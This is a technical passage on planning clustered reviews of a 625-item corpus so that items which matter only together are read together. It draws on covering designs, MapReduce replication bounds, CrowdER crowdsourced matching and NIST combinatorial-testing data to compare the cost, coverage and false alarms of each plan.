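In the earlier example, two insurance claims contain the same photograph of a dented car. An index of claimants, dates, places and amounts wouldn't connect them, and neither would a program that joins those fields. The organisers could add a field for the shape of the dent, but only if they had already thought of this fraud. Somebody who read both claims could recognise the picture. When nobody can say beforehand which feature matters, the same reader still has to see the full items, whether that is a reviewer with one cluster or a debater with the whole corpus.

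How much this matters depends on the size of the set. Suppose half of all decisive links depend on a feature that the index includes, and each line keeps that feature 80% of the time. The index then connects 32% of pairs. Adding 13 rounds of the planned schedule raises coverage to 66%, and all 26 rounds bring it to 100%, with or without an index. For triples, the index connects about 26%, and 13 rounds add less than two percentage points. Random grouping would take 209 rounds to match the index alone. Organisers worried about pairs can run all 26 rounds instead of guessing which features matter. For triples, adding fields to the index will usually help more than adding rounds.

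## What does coverage cost, and which plan is cheapest?

The 26-round schedule puts every pair of the 625 items together in a review, but it takes 650 reviews and 16,250 readings. Some other plans take less reading but give less assurance, and others depend on luck or on reviewers' suspicions. We compare the plans by counting four things each one requires.

### Four kinds of cost

Most of the work is usually reading the items, which we can measure in readings per item. Each cluster review adds work beyond that, because it needs instructions and produces a report that somebody has to read. Somebody also has to check each false alarm.

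Fourth, the plans differ in how long they take, which depends on how many stages must run one after another. Random and planned rounds need only one stage, because no round depends on the results of another. If a review takes half an hour, 650 copies of a language model could finish the schedule in half an hour, while 25 people would need 13 hours. Carrying items forward takes at least two stages, because the organisers can't pool or copy items until the first reviewers have flagged them. A procedure that updates its scores after every round needs as many stages as rounds.

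Running a fixed plan one round at a time is slower but may save reading, because the organisers can stop when they find what they are looking for. If the corpus contains one decisive pair and the reviewers never miss it, they find it after 13.5 rounds on average. If there is no such pair, the organisers have to complete all 26 rounds to find out.

### Reducer size and replication rate

Computer scientists have studied the trade-off between cluster size and readings per item in MapReduce, a method of spreading a computation over many machines. A MapReduce program copies each input into one or more groups, and a separate process, called a reducer, works on each group independently. *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation* (Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2012) describes such a program by two numbers. The *reducer size* is the largest number of inputs that one reducer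 may receive, and the *replication rate* is the average number of reducers that receive each input. In clustered review, these correspond to the cluster size m and the readings per item r.

Each output of the program depends on a particular set of inputs, and at least one reducer must receive all of them. In the same way, at least one reviewer must read the whole of a decisive set. Afrati and colleagues find the smallest possible replication rate in four steps:

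1. Work out g(m), the largest number of required sets that fit into one cluster of m items. If every pair is required, g(m) is m(m − 1)/2, or 300 for a cluster of 25.
2. Count the items, N, and the required sets, T. Here N is 625 and T is 195,000.
3. Add up the most that each cluster could cover. The clusters may differ in size, but the total has to be at least T.
4. Check that g(m)/m rises with m, so that no smaller cluster covers more sets per item read than a full one. A plan with r × N readings then covers at most r × N × g(m)/m sets.

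Since that last number must be at least T,

r ≥ (m × T) / (N × g(m))

For pairs, this gives 25 × 195,000 / (625 × 300), or 26, which is also the counting bound for covering designs. Mixing in small clusters can't reduce the reading, as the fourth step shows, because a cluster of 25 covers 12 pairs per item read and a cluster of 10 covers only 4.5.

The same steps work when only some pairs are required. Afrati and colleagues prove that m binary strings contain at most (m/2) × log₂ m pairs that differ in exactly one digit. Strings of b digits, read in clusters of m, therefore need at least b / log₂ m readings each. For 20 digits and clusters of 1,024, the minimum is 20/10 = 2 readings, so no plan can improve on the earlier two-round plan.

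The best cluster size depends on the charge for each kind of work. Afrati and colleagues suggest adding the charges for replication, processing and, if speed matters, the time a single reducer takes. In the running example, suppose reading an item takes a minute and comparing two items takes a second. The table shows the 26-round schedule and the 14-round schedule built from the plane of order 13, both of which cover every pair.

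| Plan | Total reading | Total comparing | Time for one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 rounds, clusters of 25 | 271 hours | 54 hours | 30 minutes |
| 14 rounds, clusters of about 48 | 146 hours | 57 hours | 67 minutes |

Larger clusters almost halve the reading. They don't reduce the comparing, because somebody still has to compare all 195,000 pairs, and each review takes more than twice as long. (These figures leave out the links that reviewers miss, which usually increase with cluster size.)

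Ullman's *Designing Good MapReduce Algorithms* (2012) describes a project in which this trade-off decided whether a program could run at all. A team of his students at Stanford was looking for pairs of drugs with side effects that neither drug had alone. They had a record of about one megabyte for each of 6,500 drugs and needed to compare every pair of records.

The students first planned a separate reducer for each pair of drugs. This required sending 6,499 copies of every record over the network, and they couldn't complete the job. They then divided the drugs into 65 groups of 100 and used one reducer for each pair of groups. This needed only 64 copies of each record, and the job finished easily. Each reducer had 100 times as much input, so the shortest possible running time was longer.

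The students had used unions of small groups, which take about twice the minimum reading for pairs. With 200 records per reducer, they made 64 copies of each record, while the minimum is 33.

Ullman also warns about skew, in which one reducer receives far more data than the others. If that reducer has half the data, the job takes at least half the total computing time, however many machines are available. An oversized cluster of evidence delays a review in the same way.

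Items of very different lengths cause a further problem. *Assignment of Different-Sized Inputs in MapReduce* (Afrati, Dolev and colleagues, 2015) limits the total size of a reducer's inputs instead of their number. If a reviewer can handle 5,000 tokens, for example, two memos of 3,000 tokens can never share a cluster, however many rounds there are. The organisers would have to shorten the memos or find a reviewer who can read more.

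### When only some pairs have to meet

Suppose the organisers can rule out 95% of the pairs in the running example, leaving 9,750 that might be decisive. In the worst case that Ullman and Ullman analyse, where the remaining pairs follow no pattern, this reduces the reading by far less than 95%.

Bringing every pair together takes 26 readings per item. Giving each of the 9,750 remaining pairs its own cluster skips 95% of the pairs but takes more readings, 2 × 9,750 / 625 = 31.2 per item. Using separate clusters takes fewer readings only when fewer than 8,125 pairs remain, about 4% of the total.

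Ullman and Ullman prove that sometimes no plan improves much on the better of these two. In their proof, they choose the required pairs at random. With high probability, no possible cluster contains unusually many of those pairs, so choosing clusters carefully helps little.

The theorem allows for constant and logarithmic factors, which matter a great deal in a small corpus. For two lists of 625 items with 9,750 required pairs between them, the proven minimum is less than one reading per item. In the running example, there is a better plan. The organisers can make one cluster for each item and add about half of its required partners, so that every required pair falls into exactly one cluster. This takes 9,750 + 625 = 10,375 readings, or 16.6 per item. Ruling out 95% of the pairs therefore saves about 36% of the reading.

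Ullman and Ullman also describe a recursive plan for two lists. It halves both lists, treats the four combinations of halves as separate problems, and continues until each problem fits into one cluster. Its replication rate is at most the geometric mean of the two simple plans' rates, which is no better than the lower of those rates. But the recursive plan can skip any combination of halves that contains no required pairs, so it works well when those pairs are concentrated in a few parts of the corpus.

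### Packing pairs for human checkers

*CrowdER* (Wang, Kraska and colleagues, 2012) tested this kind of packing with people recruited online and paid to find records that describe the same product or restaurant. A program first discarded pairs of records with few words in common. Each person then saw a group of up to ten records and marked the ones that matched, so both records of every remaining pair had to appear together in at least one group.

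Wang and colleagues prove that finding the smallest number of groups is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always succeeds. They use a shortcut with two parts:

1. Treat each record as a point and each remaining pair as a link. Where more than ten records form a connected network, start a group with the record that has the most links. Keep adding the record with the most links to the group until it is full, then repeat until the groups cover every link.
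2. Pack the small groups that remain into as few tasks as possible.

The CrowdER test used the catalogues of two shops, with 1,097 true matches among 1,180,452 possible pairs. A program kept 8,315 pairs, including 92.2% of the true matches, and CrowdER packed those pairs into 508 groups. Three people checked each group, for a total of $38.10. Checking every possible pair in groups of five products from each shop would have taken about 47,500 groups and cost about $3,600 at the same rates.

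Packing pairs into 508 groups meant at most 5,080 readings per set of checkers, compared with 16,630 if people had read each pair separately. When the program kept 37,641 pairs to include 99.4% of the matches, the shortcut needed 2,033 groups, while filling groups with randomly chosen pairs needed 6,422. An older algorithm did worse than random filling on some of the restaurant data, despite having a proven limit on its waste.

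Checkers' preferences also affected how long the work took. They spent about 15% less time on a group of ten products than on a list of 16 separate pairs, with similar accuracy. But the full set of lists was completed sooner because more people chose to work on them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the groups' unfamiliar format put people off. A short qualification test improved accuracy but raised the time to complete all 508 groups from 4.5 hours to 19.9 hours.

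Reviewers looking for items that matter only together would save fewer comparisons than CrowdER does. Most of CrowdER's savings come from discarding dissimilar pairs, and the camera and door entries would be among the first discarded, even though they matter together. Matches also save comparisons, since a checker needs only nine to link ten records of the same product but 45 if no two records match. Finding one decisive pair doesn't settle any of the others, so a reviewer with 25 items nearly always has to consider all 300 pairs.

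### The plans compared

The table gives the chance that a given pair of items shares a cluster in the running example. For pooling and copying, it assumes reviewers flag 3% of harmless items and 60% of decisive ones in one random round. The figures in parentheses apply if reviewers flag decisive items no more often than harmless ones. The expected number of false alarms assumes 1% of reviews wrongly report a decisive set.

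| Plan | Chance for a given pair | Readings per item | Reviews | Stages | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random split | 3.8% | 1 | 25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 26 random rounds | 64% | 26 | 650 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 77 random rounds | 95% | 77 | 1,925 | 1 | 19 |
| 26-round planned schedule | 100% | 26 | 650 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Unions of small groups | 100% | 52 | 1,378 | 1 | 14 |
| Half-overlapping windows | 5.8%, but 100% within 13 places | 2 | 51 | 1 | 0.5 |
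| One round, then pooling | 38% (4%) | 1.03 | 26 | 2 | 0.3 |
| One round, then copying | 85% (14%) | 4.3 | 107 | 2 | 1.1 |

For organisers who want every pair covered and know nothing about the evidence, the planned schedule requires the least reading. It takes a third as much as 77 random rounds and half as much as the unions, and it produces fewer false alarms than either. The unions are useful mainly when the numbers don't suit a finite plane or when nobody is available to construct one.

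Pooling costs almost nothing beyond the first round, so it is worth trying even when the organisers doubt that the flags mean much.

### False alarms

With 650 reviews and a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.9%. A top reader who treats a single alarm as proof would find wrongdoing in almost every corpus that contains none.

Suppose the corpus has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a decisive pair, and a reviewer who has both items notices the link 61% of the time, the illustrative rate used earlier for clusters of 25. The planned schedule then produces an average of 0.061 genuine alarms and 6.5 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is genuine. The proportion is the same in 77 random rounds, because genuine and false alarms both increase with the number of rounds.

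Repeated reports can still help to distinguish genuine pairs from false alarms. In 77 random rounds, a given pair shares a cluster about three times on average. If false alarms are careless mistakes, they will seldom involve the same pair twice, whereas a genuine pair may well be reported again. But some innocent pairs look suspicious to anybody who reads them together. If every false alarm came from such a pair, an error rate of 1% per review would mean that the corpus contained six or seven of them. The 19 false alarms in 77 rounds would then be repeated reports of about six pairs, and repetition would not help to identify genuine pairs.

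Reviewers should therefore name the items behind each alarm, so that the organisers can merge repeated reports and a checker reads two items instead of a cluster of 25. For the planned schedule, this reduces the checking from about 160 readings to 13. However, reading may be the smallest part of the work. If each alarm leads to a two-hour investigation, false alarms take about 13 hours under the planned schedule and 39 hours under 77 random rounds, unless many are repeats.

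### How many items are decisive sets likely to have?

Covering every triple takes at least 728 readings per item, compared with 26 for pairs, so the plan that needs the fewest readings depends heavily on k, the number of items that matter only together. Nobody appears to have measured k in large bodies of documents. The closest data come from software testing, where engineers have counted how many conditions must combine to make a program fail.

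Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven whose controller fails only when two settings are combined, high power and a time of 20 minutes. They examined 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises the NASA results. A single condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, at most two were enough for 93%, and at most three for 98%. A failure that needs only one condition corresponds to an item that is decisive by itself. Of the failures that needed more than one condition, about 79% needed two, 15% needed three and 6% needed more than three.

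The other studies found similar patterns. In 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, some failures needed as many as six. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a page updated in June 2025, reports that failures involving more than six factors "have not been found since".

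The evidence for these results is limited. Only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail for anyone to count the conditions, and failures with many conditions may be the hardest to reproduce and explain. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an earlier summary, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Kuhn and colleagues also caution that testing combinations of settings may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and evidence in a log often depends on such a sequence.

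Documents also may not follow the same pattern. Programmers don't usually intend their faults, but somebody hiding a fraud can deliberately spread the evidence over more documents. The count also depends on how the organisers define an item. If they split one long email into five messages, a pair may become a set of three or four without any change in the evidence.

Even if the pattern did transfer, the remedy would not, because a software test sets all of a program's parameters at once. One test of a program with 20 parameters therefore tries 190 pairs of settings and 38,760 combinations of six. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that this makes it possible to run 20 to 700 times fewer tests than exhaustive testing and still detect nearly as many faults. Planning also reduces the number of tests needed. In an example from NIST,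 151 planned tests cover every combination of three settings for ten parameters with four values each, while random testing needs more than 900.

A software tester can try all combinations of up to six conditions to be safe, but an organiser can't do the same with documents, because a reviewer sees only 25 of the 625 items at a time. Covering every set of six items would mean reading each item at least 18 million times.

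As an illustration, if decisive sets came in the same proportions of sizes as the NASA failures, the 26-round schedule would cover about 79% of them, nearly all of them pairs. The 806-round plan for triples would raise this to about 94%, but with 31 times as much reading. Most organisers would do better to cover all the pairs and, for larger sets, use a less certain method that requires less reading.

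### Choosing a plan for 6,250 readings

Suppose the organisers are looking for a pair and have capacity for ten readings per item, or 250 reviews of 25 items each. That is too few reviews to complete the planned schedule. They believe reviewers might flag decisive items 60% of the time, but accept that the flags may be worthless. All four plans below use exactly 250 reviews.

| Plan | Stages | Chance if flags are useful | Chance if flags are worthless |
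|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random rounds | 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 10 planned rounds | 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 249 planned clusters and one pool | 2 | 61% | 38% |
| 168 planned clusters and 82 for copying | 2 | 89% | 34% |

Planned rounds are better than random ones whether or not the flags are useful. Replacing one planned cluster with a pool of flagged items is better still, since it gives up only 300 of the 195,000 pairs. Compared with pooling, copying adds 28 percentage points if the flags are useful and loses about five if they are not, so it is the better choice if the organisers think the flags have more than about a 1 in 7 chance of being useful.

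If the results are needed immediately, ten planned rounds are the best of the four, because pooling and copying have to wait for the first reviewers. The organisers should multiply every figure in the table by the recognition rate. This doesn't change the ranking if the rate is the same for all clusters.

The choice is easier with a budget of 26 readings per item, because the planned schedule then covers every pair without relying on flags. If the organisers can add about five more readings per item, they should use them on triples. If the flags are useful, this is enough to copy all the flagged items and give a triple the 65% chance calculated earlier, whereas five more rounds of ordinary reading would add only 0.7 percentage points. If the flags are worthless, the organisers will have given up less than half a percentage point of coverage by copying.
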